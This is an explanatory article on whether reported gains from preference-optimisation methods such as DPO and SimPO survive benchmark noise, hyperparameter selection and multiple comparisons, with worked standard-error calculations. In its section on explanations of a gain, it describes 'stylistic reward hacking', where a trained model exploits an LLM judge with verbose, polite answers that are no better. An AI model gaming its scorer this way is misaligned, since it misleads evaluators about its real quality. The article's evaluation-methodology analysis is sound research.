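# Whether gains from preference optimisation hold across benchmarks and training checkpoints

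## How preference optimisation works and how its gains are reported

Preference optimisation trains a language model on comparisons between answers. Each prompt in the training data has two answers, and a person or another model has labelled one of them as better. Training makes the model more likely to produce answers like the preferred one and less likely to produce answers like the other. Developers usually apply preference optimisation late in building a chat assistant, once the model can already write fluently and follow instructions.

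Since 2023, researchers have proposed many variants of preference optimisation. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) observe in *Style Outweighs Substance* that many recent papers report only or mainly judged benchmarks, where another language model grades open-ended answers. A higher score on such a benchmark may show that a new method trains better models. It may also come from luck, tuning on the test, or answers that the grader rates higher even though they are no better, and the score alone doesn't show which of these is the cause.

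### Training on preference pairs

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of the whole answer, written π(y | x) for an answer y to a prompt x. Pretraining on a large body of text teaches the model to continue text plausibly, but not necessarily to answer questions well. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) closes much of this gap by training the model to make example answers more probable. Good example answers are often harder to collect than judgements about which of two answers is better, and *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives this as a reason for training on preferences as well.

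Their method, DPO, starts from an older and more cumbersome procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback. There, developers first train a separate reward model, which gives each answer a number r(x, y), and fit it to people's choices with the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

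Answers with equal rewards each win half the time, and a lead of about 2.2 gives a 90% chance of winning. Developers then train the language model to produce answers with high reward, subject to a penalty for straying from a frozen copy of the starting model, which is normally the SFT model. This copy is the reference model, π_ref. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

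where π_θ is the model in training and θ stands for its adjustable parameters. The KL divergence measures how far the model's output distribution has moved. It is the average, over answers the trained model produces, of log(π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)), and it is zero when the two models agree everywhere. The setting β fixes the price of moving. Without the penalty the model could drift to odd answers on which the reward model is unreliable, or collapse onto a few high-scoring ones.

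This objective has an exact solution. The ideal model takes the reference model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by exp(r(x, y)/β), and rescales the results so that they sum to one. The rescaling constant, Z(x), is a sum over every possible answer and far too expensive to compute. Rafailov and colleagues turned the solution round, so that it expresses the reward in terms of the model:

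$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

with π* for the ideal model. The Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards, and because both answers belong to the same prompt, Z(x) cancels. What remains is a loss (a quantity that training makes as small as possible) with no reward model in it. With h(y) short for the log-ratio log(π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)), the loss is

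$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\, h(y_w) - \beta\, h(y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Here 𝒟 is the set of preference data, y_w the preferred ("winning") answer, y_l the rejected ("losing") one, and 𝔼 an average over the data. Each log-ratio measures how much more probable an answer has become since training began. If β is 0.1, and training has doubled the probability of the preferred answer and halved that of the rejected one, the bracket comes to 0.14 and the implied chance that the preferred answer wins is only 53%. To reach 90%, the ratio between the two probabilities must shift by a factor of about 3.5 billion. A slight change at every token is enough to produce this shift, because each probability is a product over perhaps hundreds of tokens.

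Training also gives most weight to the pairs that the model currently ranks most wrongly. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, add that DPO's KL constraint holds at the optimum of the loss, but nothing actively enforces it before training reaches that optimum. This matters when comparing checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training.

SimPO is a DPO variant that Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, built around a mismatch they saw in DPO. DPO rewards an answer for having become more probable than it was under the reference model, but a deployed model generates text from its own probabilities, with no reference model in sight. After DPO training, they found, the preferred answer had the higher average log-probability per token in only about half of the training pairs. SimPO makes that average the reward. With a(y) short for log π_θ(y | x) / |y|, its loss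 is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\, a(y_w) - \beta\, a(y_l) - \gamma\big)\Big]$$

The new symbols are |y|, the number of tokens in an answer, and γ, a fixed positive margin by which the preferred answer's reward has to exceed the rejected answer's. The other symbols keep their meaning except β, which now only scales the reward and is not tied to a KL penalty. Its values are therefore very different, at 2.0 or 2.5 in the main SimPO experiments, against a search between 0.01 and 0.1 for DPO. Dropping the reference model cut running time by roughly 20% and memory per processor by about 10% compared with an ordinary DPO implementation. It also removes the only term that ties the model to its starting point. Meng and colleagues found that the KL divergence stayed reasonably small anyway, which they attribute to a low learning rate, varied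 data and the robustness of large models. They concede that in principle a SimPO model could reach a low loss and still degenerate.

### How the three chat benchmarks produce a score

The evidence for SimPO, as for many competing methods, came mostly from AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench. All three use a version of GPT-4 instead of human raters, but they convert its judgements into scores in different ways.

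AlpacaEval 2 has 805 instructions, chosen to resemble what users typed into the public demonstration of Alpaca, an early chat model. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes the scoring. The tested model answers each instruction once, and GPT-4 Turbo, acting as judge, compares that answer with a stored GPT-4 Turbo answer, the baseline. The judge returns a probability that the tested model's answer is better, and the win rate is the average of these probabilities times 100. According to the package documentation, PyPI's *AlpacaEval*, the software shuffles the order of the two answers, because judges tend to favour a position, and counts identical answers as half a win each. A model that the judge rates as equal to the baseline therefore scores 50. Most papers lead with the length-controlled win rate, which uses regression to estimate what the score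 would be if both answers were equally long.

Arena-Hard has 500 harder and more technical prompts. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, started with 200,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. They sorted the prompts into about 4,000 topics, had GPT-4 Turbo score each prompt for qualities such as specificity and the need for problem-solving, discarded the weak ones, and drew two prompts from each of 250 good topics. The baseline is GPT-4-0314, an older GPT-4. The judge, GPT-4 Turbo, first writes its own answer and then picks one of five verdicts, ranging from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other, with a tie in the middle. It judges each prompt twice, with the order of the answers swapped, giving 1,000 judgements per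 model. A Bradley-Terry model, the same formula that underlies DPO, converts these into a win rate against the baseline. A heavy defeat lowers the score more than a narrow one, so the win rate is not exactly the share of prompts won. Li and colleagues also resample the judgements 100 times to get a 95% confidence interval. The version in use in 2024 did not correct for length.

MT-Bench is the oldest and smallest of the three. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, wrote its 80 questions by hand, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, mathematics and coding. Each question has a follow-up turn. The SimPO comparison used the version with no baseline answer, in which the judge grades each answer on its own from 1 to 10 and the score is the average grade. Zheng and colleagues had already warned that grading answers singly may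 miss subtle differences between models.

Headline results on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard compare new methods indirectly. Each benchmark measures how often the DPO model and the SimPO model beat a GPT-4 model, and the two methods are compared by the difference between these win rates. Feuer and colleagues note that preferences between texts need not be transitive, so the choice of baseline can affect the ranking. They also list other variables that a test with an answer key does not have, including the judge's instructions and its unstated preferences.

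### What the SimPO comparison found in 2024

Meng and colleagues compared SimPO with DPO and seven other methods on two model families, Mistral (7 billion parameters) and Llama 3 (8 billion). In the "Base" settings, they ran SFT themselves on a public dataset and then trained on UltraFeedback, a public set of preference pairs. In the "Instruct" settings, they started from each family's released chat model and made new pairs by sampling five answers to each UltraFeedback prompt and using PairRM, a small ranking model, to pick the best and worst.

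The table gives the published scores for the starting model and seven of the methods. R-DPO adds a length penalty to DPO. IPO replaces the DPO loss with a squared error around a fixed target, and KTO trains on unpaired answers marked good or bad. ORPO and CPO use no reference model and include some SFT. The AlpacaEval 2 scores are length-controlled, and the MT-Bench scores come from GPT-4 Turbo as judge.

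| Setting and benchmark | SFT | DPO | R-DPO | IPO | KTO | ORPO | CPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base, AlpacaEval 2 | 8.4 | 15.1 | 17.4 | 11.8 | 13.1 | 14.7 | 9.8 | 21.5 |
| Mistral-Base, Arena-Hard | 1.3 | 10.4 | 8.0 | 7.5 | 5.6 | 7.0 | 6.9 | 16.6 |
| Mistral-Base, MT-Bench | 4.8 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 5.5 | 5.4 | 5.8 | 5.4 | 6.0 |
| Mistral-Instruct, AlpacaEval 2 | 17.1 | 26.8 | 27.3 | 20.3 | 24.5 | 24.5 | 23.8 | 32.1 |
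| Mistral-Instruct, Arena-Hard | 12.6 | 16.3 | 16.1 | 16.2 | 17.9 | 20.8 | 22.6 | 21.0 |
| Mistral-Instruct, MT-Bench | 6.2 | 6.3 | 6.2 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 6.3 | 6.6 |
| Llama-3-Base, AlpacaEval 2 | 6.2 | 18.2 | 17.6 | 14.4 | 14.2 | 12.2 | 10.8 | 22.0 |
| Llama-3-Base, Arena-Hard | 3.3 | 15.9 | 17.2 | 17.8 | 12.5 | 10.8 | 5.8 | 23.4 |
| Llama-3-Base, MT-Bench | 5.2 | 6.5 | 6.6 | 6.5 | 6.3 | 6.1 | 6.0 | 6.6 |
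| Llama-3-Instruct, AlpacaEval 2 | 26.0 | 40.3 | 41.1 | 35.6 | 33.1 | 28.5 | 28.9 | 44.7 |
| Llama-3-Instruct, Arena-Hard | 22.3 | 32.6 | 33.1 | 30.5 | 26.4 | 25.8 | 28.8 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3-Instruct, MT-Bench | 6.9 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 6.9 | 6.8 | 7.0 | 7.0 |

The figures for the weaker rival methods need some caution because some differ between the paper's main table and its appendix. On Arena-Hard, CPO scores 5.8 in the main table but 11.6 in the appendix in the Llama-3-Base setting, and R-DPO scores 8.0 in the main table but 9.9 in the appendix in the Mistral-Base setting. The DPO and SimPO figures match to within a tenth of a point.

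SimPO leads on AlpacaEval 2 in every setting. The abstract reports an advantage over DPO of "up to" 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 7.5 on Arena-Hard, but these maxima come from different models. The 6.4 comes from Mistral-Base, where SimPO scored 21.5 and DPO 15.1, and the 7.5 comes from Llama-3-Base. On Mistral-Base, SimPO also had a large lead on Arena-Hard, 16.6 to 10.4, and the confidence intervals are well apart. On Llama-3-Instruct, its Arena-Hard lead was 1.2 points, and the intervals mostly overlap.

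On Mistral-Instruct, CPO scored higher than SimPO on Arena-Hard, 22.6 to 21.0. Meng and colleagues note that CPO's answers were about 50% longer and that Arena-Hard may favour longer answers because it has no length penalty. This is plausible, since CPO's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 drops from 28.8 to 23.8 with length control. But the two methods' intervals on Arena-Hard also overlap, so there may be little difference to explain.

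MT-Bench showed little difference between SimPO and DPO. On Mistral-Base, SimPO scored 6.0 and DPO 5.9, and with the original GPT-4 as judge both scored 7.3. Meng and colleagues attribute this to the benchmark's small size and its grading of answers one at a time. Li and colleagues' figures support this explanation. Across twenty well-known models, MT-Bench separated only 22.6% of pairs with confidence, against 87.4% for Arena-Hard and 83.2% for AlpacaEval 2. However, MT-Bench scores did rise from 4.8 to 5.9 between SFT and DPO. On AlpacaEval 2, the gain from SFT to DPO was 6.7 points, only slightly more than the 6.4 points from DPO to SimPO, while on MT-Bench the same gains were 1.1 and 0.1. The two scales need not be proportional, so this proves little, but it suggests that low resolution may not fully explain the MT-Bench result.

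The GPT-4 models that served as baselines and judges are now several generations old, and the Arena-Hard prompts have changed too. SourcePulse's *arena-hard-auto*, a summary of the project's code repository, describes a version 2.0 with 500 new hard prompts, 250 creative-writing prompts, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 as judges. The SimPO comparison is still a useful example because so much of its detail is public.

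### Five explanations of a reported gain

A gain like the 6.4 points on Mistral-Base could arise in at least five ways, and more than one of them could contribute to the same gain.

The hoped-for explanation for a gain is that training with the new loss has improved the model's answers across most of what people ask of it. The evidence for this is mixed in SimPO's case. A later SimPO model, built on Google's Gemma 2, also rose on a leaderboard based on human votes, but scores on a school-mathematics test fell in several settings.

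A narrow improvement is just as real, but it holds only for certain tasks or ways of training. For example, Meng and colleagues added SimPO's division by length to the DPO loss. On Mistral-Base, this raised the DPO model's AlpacaEval 2 score from 15.1 to 21.0, almost level with SimPO. On Mistral-Instruct, it lowered the score from 26.8 to 21.7. They attribute the difference to the preference data. The Base data had a strong length bias, which the division corrects, while the Instruct pairs were of similar length and had no such bias to correct. If they are right, much of SimPO's advantage on Mistral-Base comes from correcting one property of one dataset.

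Better data can also shrink a method's lead. When Meng and colleagues relabelled the Llama-3-Instruct pairs with a stronger reward model, DPO's length-controlled score on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 40.3 to 48.2, well above SimPO's score on the old labels. SimPO's score also rose, to 53.7, but without length control the two methods now tied at 47.5. On Arena-Hard, IPO scored 36.6, SimPO 36.5 and DPO 35.2.

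Noise is any difference that would not reappear if the experiment were repeated. It comes from the random seed of the training run, which fixes things like the order of the examples, from the random sampling of answers, and from which 500 or 805 prompts happen to be in the benchmark. The judge adds a little more. *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier account of the benchmark, reports scores of 22.75, 22.93 and 23.05 when GPT-4 Turbo judged one model's answers three times at its least random setting. This small spread reflects only the judging, because the model, its answers and the prompts were all held fixed.

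Selection on the benchmark happens when researchers try many versions of a model and report the one that scores best. That version is likely to be good, but its score is also likely to owe something to luck. Li and colleagues remark that developers generally use benchmarks to choose between models. How much this can inflate the reported score depends on how many versions a team tries and how widely their scores vary. Meng and colleagues searched four learning rates for every method, and their ranges for the other settings allow twelve combinations for SimPO and three for DPO. Such settings can matter more than the choice of loss. In one series of SimPO runs on Llama-3-Instruct, changing only the learning rate moved the AlpacaEval 2 score from 38.8 to 53.7. Meng and colleagues also tuned the baselines, and complained that earlier papers had often not done so properly. Careful tuning makes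 a comparison fairer, but the best score is still biased upward if the same benchmark guided the search.

A model exploits the scorer when it learns to do something that the judge rewards but that does not make its answers better. In the clearest demonstration, which involved no training, Dubois and colleagues told a GPT-4 model first to be concise and then to give as much detail as possible, and its raw AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose from 22.9% to 64.3%. Preference training can produce this kind of exploitation without such instructions, particularly if the training labels come from a model whose preferences resemble the judge's. Feuer and colleagues use the term "stylistic reward hacking" for cases where a fine-tuned model wins with verbose, didactic and blandly polite answers.

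The five explanations predict different things when somebody repeats the comparison elsewhere:

| Explanation | On a new benchmark | With a new training seed | At a neighbouring checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| General improvement | The gain recurs, also on other kinds of task and with other scorers | It recurs | It recurs |
| Narrow improvement | It recurs on similar tasks and is missing on others | It recurs | It recurs |
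| Noise | It is zero on average, and either method may lead | It vanishes, unless the luck lay in the prompts | It shrinks or changes sign, unless the luck lay in the prompts or the run |
| Selection on the benchmark | It shrinks to whatever real gain lay underneath | It shrinks if the search picked a lucky run | It drops if the search picked the checkpoint |
| Exploitation of the scorer | It recurs under a similar judge and vanishes under a scorer without the weakness | It recurs | It recurs, and may grow with more training |

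Training again with a new seed changes the randomness in training but not the test prompts. If the 805 instructions happen to suit SimPO, it will win on them with every seed, and only new prompts can show that the win depends on those instructions. Neighbouring checkpoints are even weaker evidence, because they come from the same run and share most of its training. They are mainly useful for detecting a brief peak in performance. If a method leads at step 400 but trails at steps 300 and 500, someone probably chose step 400 for its score or got lucky with it.

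Whether a reported gain survives a rerun with a new seed depends on what the researchers selected. If they kept the best of several runs that differed only by seed, a new run will score lower. A learning rate that happens to suit the test prompts will keep its advantage on those prompts with any seed.

Exploitation of the judge can look like general improvement. If a model has learned to get higher scores from GPT-4 Turbo by writing long, well-formatted answers, the gain will appear with every seed, at every late checkpoint, and on any new set of prompts that GPT-4 Turbo grades. Telling the two apart requires a different scorer, such as an answer key, human voters, or a judge with different preferences.

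"Overfitting" describes only some of the listed reasons a gain may fail to carry over. Overfitting to an evaluation means that someone's choices have adapted to the accidents of one test, so the gain is missing on a comparable new one. Selection on the benchmark fits this definition. If a team trains each method once, scores it once and gets lucky, the gain is noise rather than overfitting, because no choice was adapted to the test, and the team needs more runs and more prompts. A narrow improvement is not overfitting either, because it holds up on new prompts of the same kind. It is a real effect, even if it doesn't extend to a mathematics test.

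Exploiting the scorer is a borderline case of overfitting. One can fairly call it overfitting to the judge if the judge counts as part of the test. But the model has not adapted to the particular prompts, so the usual remedy for overfitting, new prompts from the same source, will not fix the problem. When further training keeps improving the training objective while the true quality of the answers stalls or falls, the better term is over-optimisation, which can happen even if the team never looked at a benchmark.

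## How large a gain noise and selection can produce

A benchmark score is an average over a limited set of prompts, and a different set from the same source would give a somewhat different average. Two equally good methods will therefore almost never get the same score. Researchers can estimate how large a gap chance alone is likely to produce, and how much larger it becomes when a team reports the best of many attempts.

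### The standard error of a win rate

Miller (2024) complained in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that language-model developers still tended to print the highest score in bold without testing whether the lead could be due to chance. Miller treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from a large, unseen pool of similar questions. The researcher wants to know the model's average score over the whole pool.

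Suppose each comparison counts 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and the model would win a share p of all the comparisons in the pool. A single result then has variance p(1 − p). Averaging n independent results divides the variance by n, and the standard error is the square root:

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a model with a win rate of 25% on AlpacaEval 2's 805 prompts, the standard error is √(0.25 × 0.75 / 805) = 0.0153, or about 1.5 percentage points. Averages of many results are roughly normally distributed, so about 95% of them fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true value. This model's 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about 22% to 28%.

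The simple formula slightly overestimates the error of the raw win rate, because AlpacaEval's judge gives fractional scores, which vary less than plain wins and losses. It is only a rough guide for the length-controlled win rate, which comes from a regression and needs its own error estimate.

The formula also assumes that results are independent. Arena-Hard's 1,000 judgements per model are not, because it has two judgements per prompt and two prompts per topic, so treating them as independent would overstate the precision of a model's score. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which account for correlation between results in the same group. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, this adjustment raised the standard error of one model's score from 0.44 to 1.34.

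### Comparing two models on the same prompts

A claim that one method beats another is about the difference between two scores, which has an error of its own. If two models answer separate sets of prompts, their variances add, and two models near 25% on AlpacaEval 2 would have a standard error of 2.2 points for the difference. But the DPO and SimPO models answer the same 805 instructions. An instruction on which the GPT-4 Turbo baseline happens to do very well hurts both of them, and this shared luck cancels when an analyst subtracts the scores prompt by prompt. The standard error of the paired difference is

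$$\mathrm{SE}_{A-B} = \sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_A^2 + \mathrm{SE}_B^2 - 2\rho\,\mathrm{SE}_A\,\mathrm{SE}_B}$$

where ρ is the correlation between the two models' results across prompts. At ρ = 0 nothing cancels. At ρ = 0.5 the variance of the difference halves, which brings the standard error back to 1.5 points, and at ρ = 0.8 it is about 1.0. (Miller's own example has a slip here. It gives the reduction at ρ = 0.5 as a third, where the formula gives a half, and the 969 questions it recommends for detecting a three-point difference should be about 727.)

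Whether a published lead is statistically significant can depend on the correlation ρ. On Llama-3-Instruct, SimPO led DPO by 4.4 points on AlpacaEval 2. If the scores were plain win rates, the unpaired standard error would be 2.5 points and the lead would be 1.8 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96. With ρ = 0.5, the standard error falls to 1.7 points and the lead becomes 2.5 standard errors. On Mistral-Base, the lead of 6.4 points is significant either way, at 3.3 standard errors without pairing and 4.7 with ρ = 0.5, so a lucky draw of prompts is not a plausible explanation. Readers can't work out ρ from a table of averages, and Miller urges authors to report it.

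Overlapping confidence intervals do not show that two models are equal. Each interval includes variation that the models share because they answer the same questions, and a paired comparison removes that variation.

The same arithmetic gives the smallest gain a benchmark can reliably detect. A common standard is that an experiment should detect a real difference 80% of the time and raise a false alarm 5% of the time when there is none, which requires a true difference of 2.8 standard errors. For two models near 25% on AlpacaEval 2, with ρ = 0.5, that is 4.3 points. Detecting a true gain of two points equally reliably would take about 3,700 prompts. A small true gain also tends to be overestimated when it reaches significance. If a method is two points better, only experiments that show a lead of three points or more will reach significance, and those are the most likely to appear in a paper.

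### Prompts, sampling and training seeds

Miller splits the variance of a score into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{score}) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(x) + \mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]}{n}$$

Here x is the model's average result over many repeated answers to a given prompt, and σ² is the variance of those results. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls the two parts data noise and prediction noise. In a judged benchmark, prediction noise comes from both the random sampling of the answer and the judge.

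Drawing several answers to each prompt reduces prediction noise but not data noise. In Miller's example, where question difficulty is spread evenly, two answers per question cut the total variance by a third, four cut it by half, and no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds. Miller advises against trying to reduce prediction noise by lowering the sampling temperature, which controls how random the answers are. At a low enough temperature, a model that would answer a true-or-false question correctly 60% of the time always gets it right, and one that would do so 40% of the time always gets it wrong. This turns randomness within each question into variation between questions, which resampling can't reduce.

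A standard error calculated across 805 prompts with one answer each already covers noise from both the choice of prompts and the predictions, because the prompt, answer and judgement all vary from one result to the next. Repeated runs on fixed prompts cover only prediction noise. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle images and video, reports three runs of one model with different seeds. The standard deviation was below half a point on all five tasks measured, but the paper warns against reading this as a confidence interval, since the choice of test items is the main source of uncertainty. The same warning applies to the three GPT-4 Turbo judging runs on Arena-Hard that differed by only 0.3 points.

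On a very small test, prediction noise alone can be larger than a reported gain. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) re-evaluated models trained for mathematical reasoning, mostly by reinforcement learning. One of their tests was AIME 2024, which has 30 competition problems, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. They ran each model with ten evaluation seeds, which change the sampling of answers but not the model. DeepSeek's R1-Distill 1.5B averaged 28.7, with a standard deviation of 4.8 between seeds. Open-RS1, one of a family of models trained further from it, averaged 28.9 with a standard deviation of 6.0, although the family's developers had reported gains of 10 to 15% on this and other tests. Of the models trained from the 1.5B version, only DeepScaleR, which averaged 37.0, seemed to them to improve robustly across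 benchmarks. Hardware also affected scores, with one Open-RS model's AIME 2024 score varying by up to eight points between computing clusters.

Averaging ten seeds reduces the sampling error of the R1-Distill score from 4.8 points to about 1.5. All ten seeds use the same 30 problems, so the average is precise only for those problems.

None of these measurements involves retraining a model. A benchmark's confidence interval is calculated from one finished model, so it doesn't include chance variation between training runs. Evidence from other kinds of training suggests that the amount of this variation differs greatly from case to case. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes three fine-tuning runs of a 35-billion-parameter model that differed only in their seed. The results varied more between these runs than under any change of data or method in the study. In *Correctness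 vs Efficiency* (2026), which trained models to write code by reinforcement learning, the standard deviation over three seeds was half a point or less for a 32-billion-parameter model and about 0.7 to 1.0 points for a 7-billion-parameter one.

Pairing does not cancel the error from training seeds, because the effect of SimPO's seed is independent of the effect of DPO's. Suppose seed variation adds a standard deviation of one point to each method's score. On Llama-3-Instruct, with ρ = 0.5, the standard error of the difference then rises from 1.7 to 2.2, and SimPO's lead of 4.4 points falls from 2.5 standard errors to 2.0, right at the threshold. Removing this extra uncertainty would require more training runs rather than more prompts.

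### The best of 24 configurations

So far each method has had one try. Now suppose a team trains a method with 24 combinations of hyperparameters, a realistic number for a careful search, and all 24 models have a true win rate of 25%. Their scores will still differ, and the team will report the highest.

The probability that one score lies less than z standard errors above the truth is Φ(z), the cumulative normal curve. If the errors are independent, the probability that all k scores do is Φ(z) to the power k. The average position of the highest score follows from this:

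$$\mathbb{E}[\max] = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\, k\, \varphi(z)\, \Phi(z)^{k-1}\, dz$$

where φ is the height of the normal curve. The result is 0.85 standard errors for three models, 1.63 for twelve, 1.95 for 24 and 2.51 for a hundred. On AlpacaEval 2, 1.95 standard errors is 3.0 points, so the team can expect to report 28% for a model whose true win rate is 25%, without anybody having done anything dishonest.

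The errors are not really independent, because all 24 models answer the same prompts. Each model's error has a part that all the models share and a part of its own. If the test contains unusually hard prompts, all 24 scores drop together, and this has no influence on which one comes first. Only the separate parts do. With a correlation of ρ between the models' errors, the inflation becomes

$$1.95 \times \mathrm{SE} \times \sqrt{1-\rho}$$

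The inflation is 2.1 points at a correlation of ρ = 0.5 and 0.9 points at ρ = 0.9. A high correlation is likely because configurations of one method start from the same SFT model and learn from the same data. The true inflation is therefore probably closer to one or two points than to three.

The table shows how these quantities depend on the number of test items for models with a true score of 25%. All figures except the number of items are in points, and the Arena-Hard figures do not account for the weighting of its verdicts.

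| Test | Items | Standard error of one score | Error of a difference, ρ = 0 | Error of a difference, ρ = 0.5 | Inflation from best of 24, ρ = 0 | Inflation from best of 24, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 7.9 | 11.2 | 7.9 | 15.4 | 10.9 |
| Arena-Hard | 500 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 3.8 | 2.7 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| A test with 10,000 items | 10,000 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

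Most of the inflation cancels if both methods in a comparison get the same number of tries, but not if one gets more. The ranges that Meng and colleagues searched allow up to 48 combinations for SimPO and 12 for DPO. If they ran every combination, the larger search would favour SimPO by about 0.6 standard errors, or between half a point and one point on AlpacaEval 2, which is small compared with SimPO's lead of 6.4 points.

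Real configurations also differ in quality, and then choosing the highest score mostly finds the better model. For example, the SimPO runs that differed only in learning rate had scores spanning 15 points, which is too much for luck with the prompts to explain.

A team can remove the inflation by choosing a configuration on one set of prompts and reporting its score on another. Suppose it uses 402 of the AlpacaEval instructions to choose and the other 403 to report. If 24 models are equally good and their errors are independent, the winner will score about 4.2 points too high on the first half. Its expected score on the second half is the true 25%, because that half doesn't contain the prompts that favoured it by chance. The drawback is a larger standard error, 2.2 points instead of 1.5.

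The protection ends if the team sees a disappointing result on the second half and goes back to try more configurations, because the second half is then part of the search. For this reason the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) recommends keeping test data in a "vault" until the analysis is over. Splitting the prompts also doesn't remove the luck of training, since a model from a lucky seed will do well on both halves. To remove that luck, the team has to retrain the winning configuration with new seeds.

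Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 small image and text classifiers to measure how much choosing a model on test data inflates its score. In each run they trained 30 random configurations of a model, picked the best on validation data and the best on test data, and compared the two on the test data. Choosing on the test data raised the average score by 0.1 to 0.2 points on CIFAR-10, an image benchmark with 60,000 examples. On RTE, a language task with 2,767 examples, it added 1.3 to 2.8 points, depending on the model.

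Selecting on the test data changed the rankings more when only one model benefited. When selection used the test data for one model but not its rivals, 18 of 40 models changed rank. When it used the test data for all of them, only two neighbouring pairs swapped places, and the models in those pairs had initially differed by just 0.30 and 0.14 points. Fregonara and colleagues conclude that comparisons between models tuned in the same way remain meaningful. However, their models were often several points apart, and two preference losses that differ by half a point are more like the pairs that swapped.

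Searching longer does not always make the result worse. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found no overtuning in about 60% of the searches it analysed, meaning that those searches had not replaced a good configuration with one that only looked better on the validation data.

### Correcting for many comparisons

The more models and benchmarks a paper uses to compare methods, the more likely it is to find a significant difference by chance. At the usual 5% level, one comparison between equally good methods has a 5% chance of looking significant. With eight independent comparisons, the chance that at least one looks significant is 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%.

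The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance level by the number of comparisons. This works because the chance of at least one false alarm cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances, whether or not the comparisons are independent. With eight comparisons, each must reach the 0.625% level, which requires a lead of 2.73 standard errors instead of 1.96.

SimPO and DPO are compared eight times, on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard in each of the four training settings. With ρ = 0.5, and ignoring random variation between training runs, SimPO's AlpacaEval 2 lead on Mistral-Base is 4.7 standard errors, which easily passes the stricter test. Its lead on Llama-3-Instruct is 2.5 standard errors, which no longer passes.

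But the correction is strict, and it doesn't account for SimPO leading in all eight comparisons. If the methods were equal, SimPO would lead in all four AlpacaEval 2 settings about one time in sixteen. The Arena-Hard results add less evidence than four independent results would, because they come from the same trained models. A more thorough search for SimPO would also have favoured it in every comparison. The pattern is still hard to attribute to noise alone.

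Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, show how much a statistical correction can change which differences on a leaderboard count as significant. They compared the leading entry in a contest on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, with each of the next nine, using 8,400 test items that had played no part in the ranking. After a Bonferroni correction, only the entries in eighth and ninth place differed significantly from the leader.

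### When earlier results guide the next attempt

Bonferroni's method requires a list of comparisons that does not depend on the results. If k models exist before anybody looks at the test set, theory offers a similar guarantee for their scores. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average can stray from its expected value, leads to

$$P(\text{some score is off by more than } \varepsilon) \le 2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$$

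The possible error grows very slowly with the number of models k, in proportion to √(log k / n), where n is the number of prompts. With 805 prompts, the inequality guarantees with 95% confidence that all scores are within 6.5 points of their true values for 24 models, and within 8.1 points for 1,000 models. These are worst-case limits, and typical errors are much smaller.

Researchers usually look at a score, change something and test again, so their later models depend on the test set. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, demonstrate the possible effect using pure noise. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 test examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label. No classifier can predict such labels with more than 50% accuracy. They then simulated an analyst who kept attributes that seemed to correlate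 with the label in the same direction in both sets, and built a classifier that combined 500 of them by voting. The classifier's accuracy was over 63% on the test set but no better than chance on fresh data.

Blum and Hardt describe a similar attack. A contestant submits k random lists of yes-or-no answers, keeps those that score above 50%, and answers each item by majority vote of the kept lists. The apparent advantage grows in proportion to √(k/n), much faster than √(log k / n), even though the contestant has learned nothing about the task.

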